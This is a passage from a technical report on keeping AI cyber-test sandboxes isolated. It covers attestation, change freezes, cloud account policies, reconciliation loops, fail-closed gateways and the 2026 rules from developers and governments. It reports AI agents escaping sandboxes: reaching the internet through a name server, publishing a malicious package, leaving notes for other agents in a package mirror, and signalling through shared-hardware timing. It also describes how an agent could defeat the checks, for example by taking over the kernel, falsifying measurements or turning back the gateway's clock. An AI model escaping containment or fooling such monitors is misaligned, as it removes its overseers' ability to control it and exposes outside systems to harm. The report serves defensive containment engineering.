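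This applies only to events that IMA measures. IMA hashes files but does not inspect the memory of running programs, so an agent that exploits a flaw in an approved program may leave no new hash. IMA also depends on the kernel, and *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews several extensions of IMA and concludes that attackers can undermine all of them through the kernel. Sasaki and colleagues assume in their security proof that an attacker can't modify the kernel after boot, which is a strong assumption when the attacker is an AI model in a hacking test.

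Confidential virtual machines and enclaves reduce the number of parties the user has to trust. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area so that the rest of the machine and its administrator can't read or change it. The processor also signs a hash of the area's initial contents. The protected area is part of one program in early designs such as Intel SGX, and a whole virtual machine in newer ones such as AMD SEV-SNP.

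Confidential computing was designed to protect a virtual machine from its host. It doesn't isolate an agent as a sandbox must, because an agent inside a confidential virtual machine can open connections just as it could in an ordinary one. It makes more sense to run the proxy or gateway in a confidential virtual machine, so that an agent or engineer who controls the host can't secretly alter it. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves do restrict network access, because they can communicate only with the virtual machine that started them. But that machine can pass traffic on, so it would also need checking.

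TPM attestation can be combined with the processor's signed report. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a software TPM that runs inside a confidential virtual machine and lets Keylime attest the machine repeatedly. During registration, the machine submits the processor's report instead of a TPM manufacturer's certificate.

An enclave's attestation report contains little information about the software around the enclave. Sasaki and colleagues show that a malicious program can call a genuine enclave and the enclave will still pass attestation. Their system therefore measures the calling program as well.

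### Speed and false alarms

Repeated attestation is fast enough for long agentic runs. Schear and colleagues report that their verifier could check up to 2,500 quotes per second, enough for 150,000 machines at one quote per machine per minute. The TPM is much slower and can take half a second or more to sign a quote. At that speed, a host would need at least 20 seconds to sign separate quotes for 40 virtual machines, although it can combine several requests into one signature.

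| Source | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schear and colleagues | Shortest time to detect a violation | 110 milliseconds |
| *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) | Time to detect an unapproved script | Under one second |
| *TPM-Attest* (2026) | Keylime's first attestation of a machine | About 12 seconds |
| *TPM-Attest* | Each later attestation | Under 3 seconds |

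A physical TPM needs more than 110 milliseconds for one signature, so this figure probably comes from a virtual or simulated TPM. The measurements themselves take little time. In the bare-metal study, IMA did not noticeably slow the compilation of a Linux kernel, even though it hashed every file the compilation used.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The experiments also revealed five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Automatically generated policies reduce these problems. An operator can also avoid many false alarms by installing updates only between runs and then recording new reference values.

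### Which settings to measure

Measuring the boot process covers very little of what isolates a sandbox. The following table shows what else an operator would have to measure.

| Setting | Where it is in force | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Host's firewall | The host's kernel memory | The live rules for IPv4 and IPv6, as well as the file that they came from |
| Host's routes | The host's kernel memory | The live routes, and whether the host forwards packets for other machines |
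| Proxy's allowlist | The proxy's memory, often on another machine | The list that the proxy has loaded, with a quote from the proxy's own machine |
| Name server's forwarding rules | The name server | Which outside servers it contacts |
| Cloud firewalls, routes and gateways | The provider's network | Settings that only the provider can vouch for |

Standard file measurements can miss a change to the host's firewall. An engineer who opens a port with the usual Linux command runs an approved program, and the new rule goes straight into kernel memory without changing a file, so every hash remains correct. The demonstration policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* also excludes proc and sysfs, the virtual file systems through which Linux displays many live settings, including whether the machine forwards packets between networks.

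IMA can measure the file from which the firewall loads its rules. The policy in the bare-metal study covered every file that the administrator account read, which would normally include this one. To cover the live rules as well, the operator would need a trusted program that reads them from the kernel, removes packet counters and other values that change on their own, and adds a hash of the rest to a TPM register. If the program did this at every rule change rather than on a timer, the log would show even a brief opening in the firewall.

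Comparing hashes also misses errors in the reference values, just as drift detection misses errors in the declared state. The fault in Irregular's environments was probably there all along, so hashes based on the firm's own template might have matched in both January and June.

An operator can avoid this by having the host send the settings themselves. *RFC 9334* defines evidence to include configuration data, and it allows the verifier to apply rules more complex than a test for equality. The verifier could check the reported firewall rules against the isolation policy, or use them in a formal proof about the network. The TPM's signature would protect the reported rules from tampering in transit, but the operator would still have to trust the program that read them.

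The host, the proxy and the gateway each need their own attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe a lead attester that collects evidence from several others and passes it on, as in a large router whose components each report separately. A testing organisation that owns its network equipment could in principle attest all of it this way.

A customer of a public cloud can't do this and, according to Keylime, effectively has to trust the provider's entire infrastructure. Even the TPM is usually software that the provider runs, and no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs.

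Schear and colleagues concluded that a provider would have to add a register of its physical TPMs and a current, signed list of approved measurements of its own systems. A customer could then request a "deep quote", which links the report from a virtual TPM to one from the physical TPM underneath. This would show that the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, is the published version. It would not show how the customer's network is configured, because the same hypervisor can run in a network with or without a route to the internet.

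### A correct report from an open sandbox

Suppose an agent runs in a container on a rented virtual machine with the address 10.0.1.5. Its allowlist contains only the model's proxy at 10.0.5.10. The machine's own firewall and the provider's firewall both allow traffic on port 443 to any address, because the operator relies on routing to keep packets inside. The machine sends all traffic for other networks to the provider's router, whose route table has no route to the internet. The machine also has a public address.

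Keylime attests the machine every minute. The operator has also added a program that measures the machine's live firewall rules and routes. At hour six, an engineer preparing another test edits the provider's route table to add a default route to an internet gateway.

| Item | Hour five | Hour seven | Covered by the quote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and programs | Approved hashes | Same hashes | Yes |
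| Machine's firewall | Port 443 open to any address | Same rules | Yes |
| Machine's routes | Other networks through the provider's router | Same routes | Yes |
| Provider's route table | No route to the internet | Default route to an internet gateway | No |
| Packet to 203.0.113.7, port 443 | Dropped | Delivered | No |

At hour seven, the verifier sends a new nonce. The TPM signs the same register values as before, the signature is valid, and every hash matches its reference value. The machine correctly passes attestation because nothing on it has changed, even though the agent can reach much of the internet.

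The systems that a sandbox can reach, R(t), depend both on the state of the measured machine, M(t), and on the state of the network around it, N(t):

R(t) = F(M(t), N(t)).

Attestation can show that M(t) equals an approved state M₀. This proves isolation only if

F(M₀, N) ⊆ A

for every state N that the network might be in, where A is the set of permitted systems. In the example, M₀ meets this condition for the network at hour five but not at hour seven.

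The operator can improve M₀ by setting the machine's own firewall to allow outbound traffic only to the proxy's address. The new default route then makes no difference, because the machine drops a packet to 203.0.113.7 before it reaches the provider's router. A gap would remain if the provider's network delivered packets for the proxy's address to another machine.

The firewall should also be outside the agent's reach. If the agent breaks out of its container and takes over the kernel, it can rewrite the firewall's rules and falsify later measurements. Putting the firewall on a separate, attested gateway would force the agent to break into a second machine, but only if no path bypasses the gateway. As before, checking for such a path requires information from the provider or a probe. In the example, a probe to port 443 would have found the opening in the first round after hour six.

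### Proof between a tester and a developer

An outside tester could use attestation to prove to a developer which environment a model ran in. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic believed that the tests in Irregular's environments were offline. Attestation could have revealed the open network path, but only if it covered the network settings.

*RFC 9334* describes two patterns for attestation. In the passport model, the tester's machine gets a signed result from a verifier and can show it to several developers. In the background-check model, the developer receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier that it trusts. The passport model would let a tester keep the details of its environment confidential. The background-check model would give the developer more control over what counts as acceptable, which matters if the two organisations disagree about whether a scenario is offline.

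The developer must also know that the agent ran on the attested machine. A tester could, by mistake or on purpose, submit evidence from a properly sealed machine and run the agent on another. Schear and colleagues describe a way to prevent a similar substitution. The attested machine creates a new key and includes the key's hash in the quote, which ties the key to that machine's TPM. A developer could then accept requests to the model only over a connection that uses this key. If the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, as in Inspect, the tester would also have to prove which sandbox the program controls.

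Stored evidence could help investigators after an incident. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a way to replay past attestations during an audit, and "what if" attestation, which could let an auditor check whether an old environment would have passed a stricter policy. If Irregular had stored evidence that included its network settings, an investigator might have been able to tell whether the affected sandboxes were ever sealed.

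Most work on attestation for AI evaluations aims instead to keep the developer's model secret from the tester and the tester's questions secret from the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outsiders could securely evaluate a model's internals. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running a model in protected hardware, including attestation of the running software. Both describe designs rather than completed evaluations.

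*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype built on Nitro Enclaves. The model's developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the audit. The enclave then publishes a signed statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions. A cyber test could add a hash of the network settings to this statement.

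The prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens (units of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. At that speed, a million tokens would take more than six days. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable machine without one and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor, though the paper gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches the cost on the machine without an enclave. The researchers expect that processors with built-in support for confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

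According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested a double-blind evaluation in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2. OpenMined is a non-profit organisation that develops the software used to coordinate the trial.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and one of the two evaluations used an enclave with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. That evaluation used private questions from the industry consortium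 MLCommons. The other used prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute to test whether the model would produce content harmful in the local context.

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has built a prototype that gives an auditor limited access to a model's internals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors. Confidential computing slowed the model by about 33 percent when a tool recorded its internal activity, but by 7 percent in ordinary use. These figures come from the company whose platform hosted the prototype. The design also restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, but its purpose is to protect the model from the auditor, not to contain the model.

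In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect that enclaves and similar tools will need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. One obstacle they mention is that all parties have to be online at the same time.

The trials so far don't show that attestation can keep a cyber test isolated. The audits and the double-blind evaluations sent prompts to a model and scored its answers, so none involved an agent attacking machines over a network. But proving a sandbox's configuration may be technically easier than running a double-blind evaluation. In most outside cyber tests, the model can stay on the developer's servers, so the tester has to attest only the sandbox, the gateway and the proxy. Ordinary servers with TPMs can do this, and the large model doesn't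 have to run in an enclave.

Attestation protects less well against a dishonest tester who owns the hardware, because recent research on enclaves, including a 2025 attack based on memory aliasing, has shown that physical access to a machine can defeat its protections. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the tester to use machines in a third party's data centre, but would then have to trust the third party's network.

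## Preventing changes and cutting the connection when a check fails

An operator can make openings in a sandbox rarer by restricting changes to its settings, and shorter by cutting the connection without waiting for a person. Detection alone did not close the opening on September 20, 2026, when an OpenAI model in a training sandbox reached a public chatbot through a name server. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

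### Replacing machines and freezing changes

Nobody edits an immutable machine after it starts. To change a setting, an engineer edits the template, builds a new image and replaces the old machine. The machine needs no remote login and its system files can be read-only, so nobody can make a repair on it and forget to undo it. Attestation is also easier, because all machines built from one image should report the same hashes.

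Preventing changes to a running machine makes repairs slower. A fix that would take a minute by hand needs a new image and a new round of tests, and replacing the machine mid-run destroys the agent's work. Engineers also can't debug on the live machine.

Immutable machines don't prevent changes to the routes and firewalls of the surrounding cloud network. A change freeze forbids any change to these shared layers from launch until the run ends. The operator can enforce it by withdrawing engineers' write permissions for the same period.

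Freezes are easy to maintain for a single run but hard to sustain in a busy testing programme. Five 34-hour runs a week total 170 hours, two more than a week contains, so a shared network may never be free for maintenance if the runs are staggered. A freeze that never ends would also delay security updates to components that the agent might attack. The operator can run tests in batches or give each batch its own network. Emergencies will still require exceptions, and the safest rule is to pause all affected runs until every launch check has passed again.

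### Prohibitions that engineers cannot override

An engineer with enough permissions can lift a freeze. In Amazon's cloud, an organisation can prevent this by putting its projects in member accounts under a central management account. It then attaches service control policies, which limit what anyone in a member account can do. An action needs approval at both levels:

effective permissions = (allowed by the organisation) ∩ (allowed in the account).

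AWS explains that these policies apply even to an account's root user, whom ordinary permissions can't restrict. A testing organisation could use them to forbid new internet gateways and route changes in every account that hosts a sandbox. Neither an engineer nor an agent that stole the engineer's credentials could then make these changes.

A ban on creating internet gateways doesn't remove one that already exists. Block Public Access, which AWS (2024) introduced for its private networks, blocks traffic through internet gateways, including existing ones, whatever the route tables and firewall rules allow. In the earlier example, where an engineer added a default route at hour six, this control would have stopped the agent's packets at the gateway. It would also have contained a sandbox whose routes were wrong from the start.

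An organisation can impose the block on all its accounts and forbid exceptions, as AWS's *Declarative policy syntax and examples* shows. According to AWS's *Declarative policies*, such a setting stays in force when Amazon adds new features. A list of forbidden actions, however, goes out of date when the provider adds another action with the same effect.

AWS warns that the block does not cover traffic that arrives from connected private networks. A neighbouring network with its own exit might therefore still give an agent a way out. AWS's *VPC BPA basics* adds that some of Amazon's own services may contact outside systems on a customer's behalf, for example to look up a name. OpenAI's September incident shows that an agent can exploit name lookups, so they need a separate control. Service control policies don't apply to the management account, so no test should run there and very few people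 should have access to it.

The main drawback is that the two-way mode blocks all internet-gateway traffic in a region, apart from any exceptions. This would stop package downloads and scenarios that are meant to be online, so a testing organisation would need one account for sealed tests and another for online ones. Separate accounts could help prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, because people could tell from the account whether a scenario was supposed to have internet access.

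### Physical separation

An air gap physically disconnects the sandbox from the internet, so no change to a route or rule can connect it. But the model usually runs outside the sandbox and has to exchange messages with it for every action, so the model's servers would have to be inside the air gap too. An outside tester would then have to get a copy of the model, which developers guard closely, or run the test on the developer's premises.

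A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. One version is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An inward link can deliver software packages, and an outward link can deliver logs to a monitoring server. Neither can carry the two-way traffic between an agent and its model. Ordinary downloads don't work either, because they require confirmations from the receiver, so the operator needs software that transmits files without them.

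Developers have so far chosen something less strict. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a cached copy of the web. Models can practise search on a cached copy, but they can't do tasks that need current information or a live service. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. Full isolation isn't yet possible because tests need some outside links to run and be monitored.

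The transition has involved substantial engineering work, long delays and a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The September escape was the first that OpenAI had reported since it announced these improvements, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). It led to another pause, which lasted 11 days.

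Removing network links may not be enough if sandboxes share hardware. Constantin reports that when OpenAI tested its new defences against its strongest models, some of them passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. An agent in a sealed sandbox could in principle use such a channel to communicate with an agent in an online sandbox. Preventing this completely would require separate hardware, which adds to the cost.

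### Loops that restore the declared state

A reconciliation loop allows settings to change, but repeatedly compares the actual state with the declared state and corrects any differences. In Kubernetes, programs called controllers do this for containers, storage and networks. A loop that managed the firewall in the hour-nine example would remove the engineer's rule on its next pass. It should also record the correction and mark the run for review, because removing the rule would otherwise erase the evidence that the firewall had been opened.

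The loop itself can fail. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that crashes a controller halfway through a correction, shows it an outdated state or hides some changes from it, then compares the result with an undisturbed run. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22. The consequences included outages, data loss and security vulnerabilities. *Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports another 56 serious bugs in eleven Kubernetes operators, which are controllers that manage particular applications.

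One of the bugs Sieve found shows how a crash can cause lasting damage. A controller for the Cassandra database deleted a container and crashed before recording the deletion. After restarting, it looked for the missing container, reported an error and never finished the job. A firewall controller that crashed after deleting an old restriction but before adding the new one could get stuck in a similar way, which would leave the sandbox open.

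Mathematical proof can exclude many of these faults. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, define a property called eventually stable reconciliation. For every declared state d,

□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d)),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula requires that if d remains the declared state, the actual state eventually matches d and continues to match it. The researchers wrote three controllers and proved that each has this property. Each controller took about 2.5 person-months, and together the three needed about 24,000 lines of proof for 3,900 lines of working code. In 993 functional tests, the verified controllers showed one bug, and in 854 crash tests they showed none.

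Anvil's property is too weak for a sandbox because it sets no time limit, while the isolation requirement, R(t) ⊆ A, must hold at every moment. A controller could leave a sandbox open for an hour and still satisfy Anvil's property. The proof also assumes that crashes and failed requests eventually stop, which an agent attacking the controller might prevent. Anvil can also prove that something never happens, and a sandbox operator would want it to prove that the controller itself never opens the network.

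The researchers encountered two problems that could also occur in a testing programme. The first is that a request based on an old declared state can still be in transit when the declared state changes. If an offline test follows an online one, a late request could reopen the network. The second was a naming error that gave objects from two installations the same name, so each installation's declared state repeatedly overwrote the other's. The official controller for the RabbitMQ message broker also had this error. If two tests used the same name for a firewall object, the firewall could alternate between open and closed in the same way.

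A correct controller can also be badly configured, so *Kivi*, by Liu, Lim and colleagues, checks Kubernetes controllers together with their configurations. It explores every order in which the modelled events could occur. The search can reveal harmful interactions, but the user still has to specify which results are wrong.

Like a Terraform update, a loop restores the declared state even when that state is wrong, and it does so at every pass. Operators should therefore check that the declared state meets the isolation requirement before they let a loop enforce it. The loop also needs permanent permission to change the network, which makes its credentials valuable to an agent.

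### A gateway that fails closed

A fail-closed gateway forwards traffic only while it holds a valid permit, which is a short signed message that names the run and an expiry time. A separate program, the issuer, sends a new permit whenever all the checks pass. If a check fails, crashes or gives no clear result, the issuer sends nothing and the old permit expires. The permit also expires if the issuer is broken, whereas an automatic stop such as OpenAI's has to work at the moment of danger.

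The longest exposure has three parts:

longest exposure = detection delay + remaining permit time + time to disconnect.

Suppose the rounds of checks start at most t minutes apart and each takes c minutes. A permit lasts L minutes, and disconnecting takes k minutes. In the worst case, a path opens just after a round has tested it. That round still succeeds, and the issuer grants a permit at time c. The next round starts at time t and fails at time t + c. The permit expires at c + L, so it has L − t minutes left. The longest exposure is therefore

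(t + c) + (L − t) + k = c + L + k.

The interval t cancels out, but L still has to be longer than t, or permits would expire between rounds even when nothing was wrong. An operator who wants short permits therefore needs frequent checks.

Suppose a prober runs once in every five-minute period, and each round and the disconnection take half a minute. If the rounds start exactly five minutes apart, a six-minute permit is enough and the longest exposure is seven minutes. If the timing is random, two rounds can be almost ten minutes apart, so the permit needs to last about 11 minutes and the longest exposure rises to 12. At the pace of Anthropic's longest runs, Mythos 5 would have completed between 11 and 36 actions in that time.

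As soon as a check fails, the issuer can also send the gateway a command to disconnect. With random timing, this reduces the average exposure from about nine minutes to about four. If the command gets lost, the permit still expires.

In OpenAI's September incident, detection took 12 minutes and disconnection took about 150 more. If the alert had blocked the renewal of an 11-minute permit, the exposure would have ended within 24 minutes instead of about 162, provided the lookups passed through the gateway. OpenAI already had a rule in August that resembles a permit. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September run continued after the alert for about five times that limit.

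A gateway can't stop packets that leave by another route, so the program that calls the model should also require a valid permit. Without its model, an agent can't choose new actions. Scripts the agent has already started would keep running, so the host has to freeze the sandbox as well. The gateway and the issuer belong on machines outside the agent's reach, each with a reliable clock, because an agent that could turn back the gateway's clock could extend its own permit.

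### A design for a 34-hour run

An operator could combine these measures in five steps:

1. Before launch, the operator builds the machines from an approved image, freezes the shared layers and switches on the account-level block. The issuer grants the first permit only after a proof of isolation, a round of probes and an attestation have all succeeded.
2. During the run, the verifier tests every proposed change together with those already approved, before the change takes effect. If someone bypasses the verifier, the provider's audit log triggers a new proof.
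3. Once in every five-minute period, at a random moment, probers test the forbidden paths from every machine the agent might control. The host, the proxy and the gateway each send a new signed quote.
4. If the latest proof is still valid and the whole round succeeds, the issuer grants an 11-minute permit.
5. If a check fails or the permit expires, the gateway drops all traffic, calls to the model stop, and the hosts freeze the agent's machine and its targets.

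Anthropic's research model went looking for a missing target. Freezing the targets together with the agent keeps the exercise solvable, so the agent has no reason to do this.

The following table shows what the design would do in several situations.

| Event | What detects it | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer submits a rule that would open port 443 to every address | The proof, before the change | None |
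| An engineer opens the port by hand | A probe, or the audit log if it is faster | 12 minutes |
| An engineer opens the port by hand to one outside server | A proof triggered by the audit log | About 12 minutes after the record arrives |
| The agent runs an unapproved program on the host | Attestation | 12 minutes |
| The prober crashes | The permitted probe, which also fails | None, but the run pauses |
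| The agent exploits an unknown flaw in a package mirror that has internet access | Possibly nothing | No limit |
| A domain on the allowlist changes owner | Nothing in this design | No limit |

The 12-minute limit applies only to paths that the checks cover, and harm can still occur within that time. The design would have stopped Mythos 5 well before it published its malicious package, but a faster agent that already had working credentials for an outside system might need only one action to cause harm.

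### The cost of false alarms

A gateway that fails closed also stops some runs that were never in danger. If each round of probes independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the share of sound runs that stop at least once in the 408 rounds of a 34-hour run is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁸ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent. Attestation adds its own false alarms. If it has the same error rate and also runs 408 times, the share rises to almost 8 percent.

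| False alarms per check | Sound runs stopped, probes only | Sound runs stopped, probes and attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 34% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, because no testing organisation appears to have published an actual rate. Most false alarms would probably come from faulty equipment, such as a crashed prober or a slow test server, since a blocked probe rarely reaches the listener by accident. Improving this equipment may therefore save more runs than loosening the checks.

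A false alarm that ends a run at a random moment wastes 17 hours on average. If this happens in 4 percent of runs, the operator loses about 2 percent of all running time. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored.

The lost runs could also distort the test result. At the same error rate, a ten-hour run has only a 1.2 percent chance of a false alarm. Hard tasks usually take longer, so the gateway would interrupt them more often. If evaluators counted the interrupted runs as failures, they would underestimate what the model can do on the hard tasks, which matter most.

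Pausing the run avoids most of this loss. The gateway disconnects at the first alarm, and the operator repeats the checks while the run is paused. If the checks pass this time, someone still has to rule out a brief opening, for example by reading the audit log and the listener's record. Repeating the checks before disconnecting would be more convenient, but it would lengthen every real exposure, and the operator might dismiss an opening that closed between the two rounds.

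### Checks that share a fault

Adding more checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks independently misses 10 percent of openings. All four would then miss only one in 10,000. But if a share s of openings comes from a fault that blinds every check, the share that all n checks miss is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ,

where m is the share of other openings that a single check misses. If s is 2 percent, four checks miss about 2 percent of all openings, 200 times as many as before. A fifth check would make almost no difference.

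A wrong allowlist can pass all of these checks. Suppose someone adds a public file-sharing server to the list for an offline test. The verifier treats the server as a permitted destination, so the proof succeeds. The prober doesn't try it because only forbidden destinations count as leaks. The hash of the firewall rules matches the approved value because the operator calculated that value from the same list. The reconciliation loop restores the rule if anyone removes it, and the gateway keeps receiving permits. Meanwhile, the agent can exchange files with anyone on the internet.

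Checks can share software as well as data. A flaw in the Linux kernel could defeat a container's isolation, the host's firewall and the measurements used for its attestation. Constantin reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents chained several bugs together to escape from small virtual machines, and that OpenAI sent fixes to the kernel and to three widely used isolation tools, including gVisor. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of defence to guard against such flaws. The company had already designed its August controls so that a single compromised service could not give access to the internet, but in September one badly configured name server did.

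At least one control should therefore work independently of the allowlist. The account-level block meets this requirement if the organisation forbids exceptions, because it stops traffic through internet gateways regardless of what is on the list. The developer and the tester can also each write an allowlist from the scenario description and compare the two before launch. To test whether their checks are independent, they can add a forbidden server to the shared list in a trial sandbox with no agent inside and see whether any check raises an alarm.

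## What testing organisations and governments now require

Between the end of August and mid-November 2026, two AI developers and agencies of three governments published rules or advice on isolating AI models during tests. All five call for monitoring while the model works. None is legally binding, and none lists repeated checks of a sandbox's isolation during a run among its main requirements.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

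Anthropic concluded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. On August 31 it announced that it had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows internally. The practices apply in full to cyber tests that a partner runs with its own harness, sandbox or agent.

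By default, these tests must now run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's interface, and the keys for that interface must stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. These rules should prevent a repeat of the misunderstanding with Irregular, because a tester who follows them can't put a scenario online without Anthropic's knowledge.

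The configuration check must come before every evaluation, but an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs, so one check may have to cover several days. If an assessment lasts 72 hours, the most that Irregular typically has, and somebody opens a path at a random moment, the path will stay open for an average of 36 hours before the assessment ends if nobody checks again. Regular probes could find it within minutes.

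Testers must also confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. The requirement addresses a pattern in the 2026 incidents, but a check before launch can miss a target that disappears later, as happened with Anthropic's internal research model.

The rules on prompts are now more precise. Each prompt must list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It must phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"), so that the prompt remains valid if the sandbox turns out to be open. But the reruns of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that even a clear instruction may not restrain a model for a whole run.

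During the run, a monitor that has been given the exercise's scope must track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and also end the exercise automatically, because the person may not act on the alert. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

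The rules don't require testers to record the results of their checks, show them to Anthropic or submit to an audit. Anthropic therefore couldn't distinguish a tester who forgot the check from one whose sandbox passed it. The rules also don't specify what should happen if the monitor crashes.

Anthropic already used stricter controls elsewhere. In a security programme that began in April, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had automated reviewers check changes to infrastructure code before engineers merged them. The company acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially third-party ones.

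### Changes at AISI and OpenAI

After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, supported the work. On October 1, AISI announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of a longer effort.

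AISI does not intend to impose rules on anyone else. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, offers the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort to develop best practice, which it says could later inform formal standards. AISI also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Since AISI tests Anthropic's models with their safeguards off, it is presumably among the organisations that Anthropic asked to follow its practices. A government institute may therefore have to accept a company's rules to keep its access.

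OpenAI's main document, from October 23, concerns the environments where the company trains and evaluates its own models. It describes offline environments, several layers of isolation and an extensive campaign in which OpenAI's strongest models tried to break through those layers. The models found new paths to the internet, among other weaknesses. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

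Such a campaign is good evidence about the design of a sandbox, and better than a review of configuration files, but it can't show that the settings are still right a month later. Outsiders also learn little from it about the sandboxes of firms such as Irregular, which test OpenAI's models on their own systems.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to more of the workloads in which its models use tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had previously concentrated on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning with its most advanced models. The new system examines a model's internal activity at every token it produces.

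The goal is to alert safety teams to concerning behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour can pass before they are expected to pause the activity. At the pace of Anthropic's incident runs, Mythos 5 would complete 55 to 188 actions in that hour.

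### American and Australian guidance

Two days before the US government published its guidance, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the Trump administration for stronger measures. They wanted mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, including more rigorous tests of whether models can evade a sandbox (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

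On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.) *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the advice is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

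The ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Two of them directly concern whether a control works. Operators should validate and secure their monitors, and they should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The second practice belongs to the recovery stage, so it applies after an incident, and in Irregular's environments nobody knew for months that an incident had occurred.

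*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before putting them into use. The agencies also advise testers to search their environments for places where agents could leave notes for each other, as OpenAI's agents did in the package mirror. They recommend that companies write policies on when to shut down a test, and that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart one.

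The agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in early October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors, because there is too much data for people to review. In a sealed sandbox, a simple rule about network traffic can do some of the monitoring, and Anthropic's practices allow rule-based monitors as well as model-based ones.

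Another recommendation is to work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't hire established security firms. The critics have a point about checking isolation, because finding an open route or a forgotten firewall rule is ordinary security work. Judging why a model used it, however, requires the expertise of an organisation like METR.

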